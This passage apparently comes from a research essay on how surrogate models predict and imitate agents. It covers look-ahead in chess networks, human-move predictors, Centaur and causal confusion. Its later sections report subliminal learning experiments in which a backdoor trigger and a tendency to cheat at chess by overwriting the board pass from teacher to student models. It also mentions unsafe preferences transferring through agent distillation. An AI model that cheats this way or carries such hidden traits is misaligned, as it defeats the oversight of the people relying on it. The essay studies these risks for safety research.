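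Such a model can only guess the first town, so it is right 20% of the time, with a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. It predicts the other three towns perfectly, so in training it gets 80% of the towns right, with an average loss of 0.40 nats per town. When it has to write a whole route by itself, it picks the wrong road four times out of five and follows that road to the end without error. The model has no destination, though someone watching might conclude that it was trying to reach the wrong town.

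Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. They found that both a transformer and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, failed on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on. The shortcut also makes it harder to learn which road to choose, because once a model can predict the later towns from the earlier ones, those towns no longer provide any training signal about that choice.

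One proposal was to make the model predict several future tokens without seeing the correct ones in between. This helped in some settings, but *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that it did not work consistently. Later changes to the training signal worked better. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), ordinary next-token training still failed, but a model that also learned to predict the order of later tokens reached perfect accuracy on a graph with five paths. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examined small transformers trained to predict two tokens ahead, and their attention patterns showed that they reasoned backwards from the goal.

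Ordinary next-token prediction can also succeed if the model is trained to predict more of the text. In the original set-up, the model learned to predict only the route, with the list of connections given as context. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that standard transformers learned the task perfectly when they also had to predict the list. They needed far more data, and training used up to 50 million examples, compared with at most 200,000 in earlier work. The original failure therefore came from a training signal that rewarded the shortcut and taught the model little about the graph, not from a limit on what next-token predictors can do.

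Leela's network receives a chess position and has to predict the search's preferences with none of the solution filled in. A surrogate that learns from a log of actions has to predict some steps this way, but it predicts others after seeing part of the plan carried out. For example, a traveller going from Oslo to Nairobi may fly to Frankfurt, take the connecting flight, and then take a taxi to a hotel. Someone who has seen the first flight and the ticket can predict the rest without planning anything. Accurate predictions of the later steps would therefore be weak evidence that the surrogate could have planned the trip.

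Language models are trained on both kinds of prediction. They predict problem statements as well as solutions, which resembles the condition in which transformers learned the path-finding task. They also see many finished plans whose early steps reveal the later ones. The models probably plan in some parts of a task and not in others, and an average prediction score would hide this variation. Larger problems may also remain difficult. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which transformers learned to search small graphs but did worse as the graphs grew, even when they could write out the search steps.

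### Whether inspection can identify the kind of surrogate

Inspection has been most successful at showing that a mechanism exists. If changing a network's representation of the third move changes its choice of the first, the network must use some look-ahead. Showing that there is no look-ahead is much harder, because a researcher may look in the wrong layer, test positions that don't require planning, or miss a computation that the network spreads across many parts. Lin and colleagues found that several features in different layers could carry the same information about a bishop, so removing any one of them had little effect.

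Chess also makes the work unusually easy, because the researchers knew the best moves and could guess that the network would store information about a move on its destination square. A language model that is planning a negotiation has no equivalent of a destination square. Even in chess, Lin and colleagues could not interpret some of the features they found, and automated explanations from language models were unreliable.

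To tell a faithful simulator from a planning surrogate, researchers would have to compare the order and content of the surrogate's steps with those of the target agent, because finding look-ahead is not enough. They could do this for Leela by logging every position its search visits, but they would have no such record for a human target. To show that a surrogate has an objective of its own, they would need to find the representation it uses to rank outcomes, change it, and check that its plans change to match. Steering Leela away from safety changed the moves it preferred, but did not show that the network had been searching for safe outcomes.

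Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's forgotten puzzles to earlier findings in language models, where a correct answer was readable in the middle layers but lost in the late ones, either because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. Someone who inspected only the middle layers would have predicted the wrong output. Leela's outside search corrects many of its overrides, but in a model that runs without such a search, they affect its answers uncorrected. To predict what a surrogate will do, researchers therefore have to trace a computation through to the output, which is much more work than finding it.

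## Whether predicting human mistakes requires copying human reasoning

If a surrogate makes the same mistakes as a person, that might suggest it works the way the person does. A teacher similarly suspects copying when two pupils give the same wrong answer, because there are many possible wrong answers and only one right one. If that were true of surrogates, good predictors of people would be faithful simulators with human limits built in. When the target is a person, researchers usually have only the person's choices as evidence, so it matters how much they can infer from the mistakes.

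### An actress playing a part

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that matching someone's mistakes doesn't require thinking as they do. Language models are trained to predict human errors, which is a different task from making them. An actress who knew someone well enough to foresee their mistakes could reproduce them on stage without being as error-prone herself.

Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The writer of "10403, 101, 103" picked the primes and multiplied them. A model predicting the text from left to right gets 10403 first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which becomes extremely hard as the primes get longer. Similarly, a model has to predict experimental results that the writers learned by running the experiments. Yudkowsky concluded that the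 training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models learned to solve it by thinking as humans do.

Jan Kulveit, who studies agents with limited computing resources, agreed that training on human text doesn't cap a model at human ability. But he argued that the difficulty of the task doesn't determine how the model thinks. Human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no ceiling either, since a physicist's input includes data from particle colliders. He added that an incentive doesn't show what a system will learn, since people have a strong incentive to predict lottery numbers but can't.

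Kulveit argues that whether a predictor copies human reasoning depends on how it spends limited computation. In his account, the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that caused it. Trying to predict individual random errors would waste computation, as it would with lottery numbers. A limited predictor might therefore think much as people do or very differently, and the training objective alone doesn't determine which.

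Which errors count as random depends on what the predictor knows. Random errors add to the entropy term in the prediction loss, but this term shrinks if the surrogate gets more information about the person. A slip that looks random across thousands of chess players may be one player's habit. According to *Matilda* (2026), further training on a single player's games improves move prediction by 4–5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that reads your entire social media history and gives a 20% probability to the nonsense word you are about to invent. Kulveit replies that this would take so much data and computation that the example has little bearing on any system people could build.

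Kulveit's claim about systematic errors matters most here, and he says only that emulation is "often" the simplest way to predict them. Whether emulation is simplest in a given case depends on the error and on what else the surrogate has to predict.

### A pupil who never borrows

Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in each column from the larger. For 52 − 27, she works out 5 − 2 = 3 and 7 − 2 = 5, and writes 35 instead of 25. Her worksheets contain only two-digit numbers, with the larger number first. Of every 100 problems, 40 need borrowing, and she gets all of those wrong.

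A surrogate could match her error rate by answering correctly 60% of the time and giving a random wrong answer otherwise. But it and she would both be right or both be wrong on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of problems. Three better surrogates reproduce every answer she gives. One is a table of her answers to all 4,005 possible problems. Another copies her procedure. The third, a corrector, computes the true answer and, if the second number has the larger units digit, adds twice the difference between the units digits. For 52 − 27, that gives 25 + 2 × 5 = 35.

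The correction is exact. Let the tens digits be A and B and the units digits a and b, with b larger than a. Then

true answer = 10(A − B) − (b − a)

pupil's answer = 10(A − B) + (b − a),

and the two differ by 2(b − a). If the pupil also miswrites one answer in twenty at random, each surrogate can add the same slips and match her full distribution of answers.

The predictors give different results for the three-digit problem 302 − 147. The pupil writes 245, and the copy of her procedure gives the same answer. The corrector finds the true answer, 155, and adds 10 to get 165, while the table has no entry for this problem.

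The corrector and the copy also differ in what a user could get out of them. Removing the last step of the corrector, which resembles Yudkowsky's actress, leaves a program that subtracts correctly, at least on the problems it handles. The copy never works out the true answer to a borrowing problem.

For a surrogate of this pupil alone, copying her procedure takes less work than finding the right answer and then altering it, as Kulveit would expect. But a surrogate of 10,000 pupils, most of whom subtract properly, needs a correct method anyway. Adding a small adjustment for each common mistake may then use fewer resources than storing a separate procedure for every kind of pupil, so limited resources can favour the actress too.

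### Chess players' blunders

Chess offers a large record of human mistakes, with engines to identify them and ratings to measure the players' skill. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduces Maia, nine networks trained on this record to predict human moves. Each network learned from 12 million online games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1900. It predicts the next move from the position and the last few moves, without search.

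The networks correctly predicted up to 52.9% of human moves, and each did best on players in or near its own rating band. Stockfish matched only 33–41% of human moves and Leela at most 46%. Limiting Stockfish's search depth did not make it play like a weak human, since it predicted strong players better than weak ones at every depth reported. Human mistakes are therefore not just what a good planner would do if it looked fewer moves ahead.

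Adding a small tree search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5–10 percentage points. This makes sense if search finds flaws in tempting moves that the human player missed. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer predictor, Maia-3, which also works without search, predicts 57.1% of moves. The best earlier model predicted 55.9% with search and 55.7% without it, so search added only 0.2 percentage points.

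These results are evidence that a surrogate can predict people without running a strong planner and adjusting its output, but they cover only fast chess. Maia-3 learned from games in which each player has a few minutes in total, and people calculate more when they have more time. Maia's networks might also look ahead within a single forward pass, as Leela's network does.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, meaning a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, it was right 71.7% of the time. It outputs only a single number, so it can't play chess. The Maia networks, which predict moves, were much worse at predicting blunders. Predicting whether a player will blunder is thus a different skill from predicting which move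 they will play.

The closest test of Yudkowsky's actress uses Maia-2, a single chess network that takes the player's rating as an input and plays like a weak player when the rating is set low. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) asked in *Playing Dumb* whether the low setting removes chess knowledge from the network's internal state or only changes how the network uses it. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but finds the best move at a higher one. They then trained probes to detect 172 features of a position, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and the rating setting made almost no difference.

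Next, they retrained only the final layer, which converts the internal state into a move and contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. At ratings below 1200, the share of new positions in which the network chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A final layer trained only on internal states from the highest rating reached 80.0% when they applied it to internal states from those low ratings. The information needed for good moves was therefore present while the network was blundering, much as the corrector computes 25 before it writes 35.

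The 82.8% figure overstates how well the network would play if it simply stopped imitating weak players. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each of 71 features and tested it on positions where that feature mattered, so each layer was in effect specialized for its test. On positions where other features mattered, these layers did worse on average than the original network at all but the lowest ratings. A different method, which amplified the relevant internal features without retraining Maia-2, raised the figure from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it to only 16.3%.

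The experiment also can't show that Maia-2 blunders in an inhuman way. A beginner who loses a queen can often see the threat as soon as someone points to it, so people may also fail to use what they know. Jiao and colleagues had no comparable measurement of human players. Their result may also arise partly because one network had to predict players of every rating, like the surrogate of 10,000 pupils. Repeating the test on the 2020 network trained only on games by 1100-rated players would show whether a surrogate of weak players alone has as much unused knowledge.

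Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined how the rating changes the computation in Maia-3. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and measured how much each removal changed a move's score. For forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, the average depth of the influential heads rose with every increase in rating, by between 0.52 and 0.88 layers in total. Deeper heads contributed more as the rating rose, while one shallow head contributed about the same at every rating.

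Litman notes that human players also plan further ahead as they improve, but a shift to deeper layers does not mean a longer plan. If it did, the shift should be larger for longer checkmates, but the shifts for checkmates in one, two and three moves were statistically indistinguishable. Even blunders shifted to deeper layers. The network does something different when it imitates a stronger player, but there is no sign yet that this difference matches the one between weak and strong humans.

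### Centaur and the missing instructions

Centaur, a language model, covers a much wider range of human error. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, further trained Llama on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in psychology experiments. They left Llama's original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. They calculated the loss only on participants' responses and kept 10% of participants for testing.

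On those participants, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the specific experiments. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a probability of about 64%, and a loss of 0.56 corresponds to about 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

The two-step task is an experiment that tests whether people choose by habit or by planning. A participant chooses one of two spaceships to look for treasure. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other one. Suppose ship A makes a rare trip to ship B's usual planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone acting from habit would choose ship A again because that choice led to treasure. A planner would choose ship B because it usually flies to the planet where the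 treasure was. Real participants range from pure habit to pure planning, and some mix the two.

Binz and colleagues let Centaur play whole games, feeding its own choices back to it, and its simulated players showed the same range. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, however, found systematic differences from people on other tests of this harder kind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur reproduces the human pattern of errors but has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice. Leela's network has no explicit planning mechanism either, yet it looks ahead. Centaur might plan in some games and follow habits in others, or it might use rules that produce both patterns. We can't tell which from the distribution of choices.

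Some evidence suggests that Centaur is more than a lookup table. It predicted people's choices in a version of the two-step task that replaced spaceships with magic carpets, a story that was not in its training data, and again beat the specialised model (0.51 nats to 0.61, where lower is better). Its internal activations also predicted human brain activity better after the extra training. But a brain and a network could both keep track of the last reward, for example, and then use that information differently.

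Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur relies on shortcuts. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and altered the input in three ways. They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial, removed everything except the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

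Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the sequence of choices. It always did better with the original text, so it was using the instructions or the trial descriptions to some extent. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and depends on superficial statistical cues.

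If a participant repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a surrogate that uses only this tendency has an average loss of −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing at random between two options. The surrogate would look like a fairly good model of the person without containing anything about spaceships, rewards or goals. Testing on new participants wouldn't expose the shortcut, because they tend to repeat their choices too.

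The misleading-instruction test is weaker evidence because Centaur was trained to predict participants, not to follow instructions. The participants in the records never saw the instruction to press J, and the choices in Centaur's input showed them pressing other keys too. Even a predictor that interpreted the instruction correctly could reasonably predict that the participant would not follow it. The corrector would likewise disregard "always answer 7" written at the top of a worksheet full of the pupil's usual answers. A fairer test would give real people altered instructions, record how their behaviour changed, and check whether Centaur predicted the change.

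Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that the critique doesn't refute the wider Centaur programme, since it covers only four tasks and Centaur still does best with its full input. He thought the critique did enough, however, to shift the burden of proof. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because the same approach could fit almost any data with statistical regularities. That is a fair objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it leaves open what the network computes, which could include a good deal of reasoning that Binz and colleagues didn't intend.

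### Planning without a human method

Even direct evidence of planning wouldn't show that a surrogate plans as people do. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", they found internal features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It had chosen words partly to reach a rhyme it had already selected.

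Poets also often choose the rhyme first, so the model's strategy resembles a poet's, but they carry it out differently. A poet can try a line, dislike it and cross it out, whereas the model has to produce each word in a single pass through its layers. The model, Haiku, had also received training beyond text prediction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this planning came from learning to predict human writers. In Christiano's terms, the model might plan because it copied the way people write verse, or because planning helped it predict verse.

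### Matched mistakes as safety evidence

As with the coin in the corridor, more data of the same kind can't distinguish between the pupil's three best surrogates. In practice no surrogate of people is perfect, and its errors give some information. If Centaur kept failing where people plan and succeeding where they follow habits, that would suggest it lacked their planning. But researchers have to look for such patterns, because an overall score hides them.

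Developers could therefore go wrong in two ways. They might see a surrogate make a weak player's mistakes, conclude that it contains only a weak player's rules, and stop testing. Maia-2 shows why that would be unsafe, since retraining one layer recovered much better moves. Or they might conclude that the surrogate has copied human reasoning, and rely on it to keep human limits and restraint in situations no person has faced. It might instead behave like the corrector, which matches the pupil on every familiar problem but departs from her on the first three-digit one.

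Jiao and colleagues retrained Maia-2's final layer using the best move as the correct answer, so the preference for strong moves came from their training target. The knowledge they found in the network is therefore not a hidden goal of winning. Before the retraining, the network used the same knowledge to predict which pieces a beginner would lose.

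## What a surrogate does outside its training data

The three surrogates of the pupil who never borrows gave the same answers to every two-digit problem but disagreed on the first three-digit one. A wrong answer in arithmetic does little harm, but when the target agent pursues a goal, developers need to know whether its surrogate will still pursue a goal in situations unlike those recorded, and whether that goal will be the same as the target's.

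### What past behaviour reveals about new choices

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how well an observer can predict an agent's choices in a new environment after watching it in an old one. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer had to guess what a person wanted, but this one knows that the agent wants to maximise a measured outcome Y and always chooses what it believes is best. The only thing the observer doesn't know is how the agent believes the world works.

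Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each calculated by a formula from other variables and unobserved influences. To predict the effect of fixing a variable, one replaces its formula with the fixed value and recalculates the rest. The agent makes whichever decision gives the highest expected Y in its model. The researchers also assume that the agent is competent in the old environment, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of each decision there.

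An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision. The observer can rule out a decision only if it is worse than some alternative in every causal model that fits the observations. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, whose results also depend on blood pressure. In the old environment, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Among them, A helps half and B helps everyone. The AI then moves to a clinic where all patients take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at that level. B may not be the better choice there, because patients who reach that level naturally may differ from those the drug brings to it, and the observations don't show how the other 60% would respond at that level. In one causal model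 that fits all the data, A would help 20% of the clinic's patients and B would help 80%. In another that fits equally well, A would help 80% and B 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

The general condition compares the worst case for one decision with the best case for the other. Let q be the share of patients who had the fixed blood pressure level in the old environment, and let s_A and s_B be the success rates among them. In the worst case for B, it fails for everyone else. In the best case for A, it works for everyone else. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out A only if

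q · s_B > q · s_A + (1 − q).

Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. With the same success rates, the condition would hold if q were above two thirds. Past behaviour is therefore informative about a new environment to the extent that the old one resembled it. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact, meaning that whenever it fails for every alternative to a decision, the observer can't rule out that the agent will make that decision.

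Watching the agent in several environments where experimenters have fixed different variables can narrow the possibilities. But if the agent learns that part of its environment has changed in an unspecified way, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. Prediction also gets harder if the agent has learned a proxy for Y. If nothing links the proxy to Y, past behaviour again rules out nothing. If the two usually agree in the old environment, past behaviour still gives some information, but less than it would without the proxy.

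A surrogate trained on behaviour alone has less information than this observer. Its data usually contain situations and actions but not outcomes, and a skilled target rarely shows what bad decisions lead to. A low prediction loss therefore can't guarantee that the surrogate will choose as the target would after a change, even if the target is perfectly rational and the surrogate has learned the target's goal exactly. Developers who watch a planning surrogate from outside face the same limits. They are worse off with a heuristic surrogate, because they can't rule out a decision on the grounds that the surrogate would expect it to turn out badly.

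These are worst-case results because they allow for every causal model that fits the data. Doctors know a good deal about blood-pressure drugs, and training on medical textbooks gives a language model a good deal of this knowledge too. Bellot and colleagues show that even modest knowledge about which variables share hidden causes narrows the range. A surrogate with such knowledge may predict a doctor well in the new clinic, but developers then depend on that knowledge being right, and they can't confirm it from the doctor's past decisions.

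### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Engineers ran into a simpler version of this problem in self-driving cars. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a network that learns to drive by imitating a person. The camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly by checking the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to predict braking from the pedestrian, and it drives well.

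The brake light is a thought experiment, but the researchers measured the same effect in simple control tasks and Atari games. They trained two networks on the same demonstrations and gave one of them the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. Both predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When the networks chose the actions themselves, the one with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it scored lower despite having a lower prediction loss.

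de Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator. A network that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that could not, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had about twice as many collisions, though those counts varied widely between runs.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the common form of this error the copycat problem. Suppose a recorder saves ten frames a second while a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. The driver repeats the previous action in 299 of the 300 frames after the first, then pulls away in the last one. A surrogate that always repeats the previous action matches the driver in 99.7% of those frames, but it would never leave the light if it were driving the car.

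This surrogate has no goal of staying at the light, and nothing in it resists being moved. Heuristic surrogates typically fail this way, with no goal to carry over. The same confusion can also affect a planning surrogate's goal. The pharmacy surrogate that bought up the antivirals had learned to pursue full shelves, which usually result from the buyer's good work but aren't the purpose of that work.

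De Haan and colleagues propose intervening to correct this. Their method trains one network to act under many different assumptions about which inputs matter. It then finds the right assumption by trying out the resulting policies, or by asking the expert what to do in the situations where those policies disagree most. Collecting more ordinary demonstrations works less well, because the light and the brake occur together in those too. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) write in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that causally confused agents have a low loss on recorded data but perform poorly once they act.

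### Reading plans and running simulations

Developers with access to the agent itself can do better than watch it from outside. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compares two ways of using that access, with four agents trained on Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a badly placed box can make a level impossible to finish. Two of the agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly with a learned model of the game. A third, DRC, has no separate planning procedure but behaves in some ways as if it plans. The fourth, IMPALA, shows no sign of planning.

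The researchers then trained predictors to forecast each agent's next five moves, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, a predictor that saw only the current position and move succeeded 40% of the time. When it also saw the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most, it succeeded 87% of the time. For DRC and IMPALA, giving the predictor the agent's internal activations helped only moderately.

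For those two agents, the researchers instead used simulation, running the agent for five steps inside a learned model of the game and giving the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans, because the learned model was nearly perfect. The researchers then made the models worse by shrinking the network, making some of the agent's moves fail at random, or displaying the agent slightly away from its true position. Accuracy on future moves generally fell less for the predictors that read plans than for those that used simulation. For predicting whether the agent would step on a marked square, neither method was consistently more robust.

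Chung and colleagues suggest that a planner can still form a usable plan with a poor model, as long as the model is roughly right about which positions are good. A simulated agent, by contrast, may encounter positions unlike any in its training and behave strangely. However, they read plans from one pair of agents and simulated the other pair, so the agents themselves may account for part of the difference in robustness.

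A plan shows what the agent's hidden beliefs imply for its next moves, which Bellot's observer lacked. But a neural surrogate that plans is more like DRC than MuZero, since it has no labelled list of candidate moves. Simulation doesn't need such a list. Developers can copy the surrogate and run it in any environment they can build, and the forecast is as good as that environment. Simulation helps least with the situations that worry people most, such as a surrogate gaining real power, because nobody knows how to simulate them accurately.

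### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The new situations discussed so far have at least resembled the recorded ones, but copying a model on one task can also change what the copy does on an apparently unrelated task. Alex Cloud and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is instructed to love some animal, such as cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining replies. It then becomes more likely to name the teacher's animal when asked for its favourite. In one of the paper's experiments, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

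The student can pick up a trait from unrelated data because the same weights affect both. Suppose the teacher and student each start with two weights, u and v, both at 0. A model's fondness for owls is u, and its output on a number task is u + v. Training the teacher to like owls moves its u to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student then trains only to match that number output. Gradient descent changes the student's u and v equally, because each contributes equally to the output, and stops at u = v = 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's fondness for owls, without having trained on any data about owls.

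Cloud and colleagues' theoretical result covers the general case for one small training step. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the outputs the student copies. With a squared-error loss, the student's first step is η JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

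Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If Δ was a small step that improved the teacher on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step can't make the student worse at that task, and it usually makes the student better.

The result doesn't cover the thousands of steps in real training, so Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect persists. They repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues that uses a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs. It then recognised 55% of digits on average, compared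 with about 10% for guessing. The student's training steps pointed only very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the three outputs as well as before.

The argument requires both models to start out the same. If a second model's fondness for owls were u − v instead of u, the same training on numbers would leave it at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Beyond Owls*, where they trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training on the answers raised a Qwen student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from another family, Nemotron, stayed at about 10%, although it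 reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

### How much can pass this way

An animal preference is much simpler than a mesa-objective, so Dubiński and colleagues tested more complex traits. One was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names.

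The trait most relevant to mesa-optimization was cheating. The teacher played chess against an engine it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. The researchers steered the teacher's activations so that it nearly always tried to cheat, then trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, while the original model tried in 10.9%. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers tried in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers doesn't by itself cause cheating.

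The students cheated competently, though cheating takes several steps and the setting had nothing in common with lists of numbers. The experiment doesn't show that they acquired a new search procedure, because the original model could already cheat and sometimes did. The numbers may only have made cheating more likely. In most of these tests, the students also received the teacher's probabilities for 32 possible next tokens at each position, which carry much more information than the text alone.

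*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of what passes between language models. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, and the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same direction. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost nothing transferred. This also explains why transfer fails between model families, which represent the same concept by different directions. The explanation may be incomplete, since Dubiński and colleagues found that a single added direction reproduced their students' new skills less well on unfamiliar inputs.

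The effect is fragile in language models. These experiments mostly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaks when the addition is of moderate size and disappears when all the weights are trained. Transfer also depends on context. The student that named the wolf 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time without the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in any of three language models when all the weights were trained. LoRA does not account for the whole phenomenon, however, because the digit network didn't use it.

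Ordinary outputs may also carry less than these set-ups suggest. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a teacher model to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained a student only on the teacher's answers about handwritten digits. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion. A very small network of a simpler kind passed on about 41% of it, and wider versions passed on less.

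Other work suggests a practical risk. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student agent inherited an unsafe preference from records of safe tasks, even after keyword filtering. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student taught the next, and traits that reached the first student faded slowly or held steady.

These results undermine the argument that surrogates are safe because a model trained to copy a narrow behaviour acquires only that behaviour. The argument would hold for the courier's table, where each situation has its own entry, but in a neural network the weights that produce number sequences also help produce everything else. Inspecting the training data for signs of a bad goal is therefore not enough, because training on the data can pass on a trait that doesn't appear in them. Bellot's bounds allow for every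 model that fits the data, but training is more likely to produce some of those models than others. When the surrogate and its teacher share starting weights, training favours models that resemble the teacher.

This tendency matters for distillation within a model family and for developers who train a new model on its predecessor's outputs. It doesn't apply in the same way to surrogates of people, because no network starts from the same weights as a human brain. Whose goal carries over to these surrogates still depends on what the records contain and on the network's inductive biases.

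### An imitator that asks for help

A surrogate could request help in a new situation instead of guessing. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) develops the theory behind the cautious imitator that requested help when it couldn't distinguish an honest bookkeeper from an embezzler. This imitator never stops learning, and it acts in an environment that never resets. Earlier theory assumed that an imitator could start again after a disaster.

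The imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. It uses a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For example, if three models have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and α is 0.05, it uses the first two. As with the bookkeepers, the more these models' predictions differ, the more often the imitator defers to the demonstrator. If the coin in the corridor moved, a model in which the agent pursues the coin would predict different actions from one in which the agent heads right, so an imitator using both would usually defer.

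Cohen and colleagues prove three main things. If w is the prior weight of the true model, the imitator takes that model seriously at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. Requests for help become rarer over time. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ_t³ ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

As long as the imitator gives the true model enough weight, an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. This holds for any event, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance.

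The guarantee has demanding assumptions. The true demonstrator must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic for a computer model of a person. Someone must set α well below w without knowing w. For the last result, the world and the demonstrator must also respond the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. The demonstrator must always be available to answer.

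The bounds are also numerically weak. The bound on unlikely events shrinks very slowly as the event gets rarer. Even in the most favourable case the formula allows, with two actions and only 100 steps, it is useful only for events with probability below about 10⁻³⁹ under the demonstrator. The bound on requests grows with the fourth power of 1/w if α stays a fixed fraction of w. When the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, every bit needed to describe the demonstrator multiplies this bound by 16.

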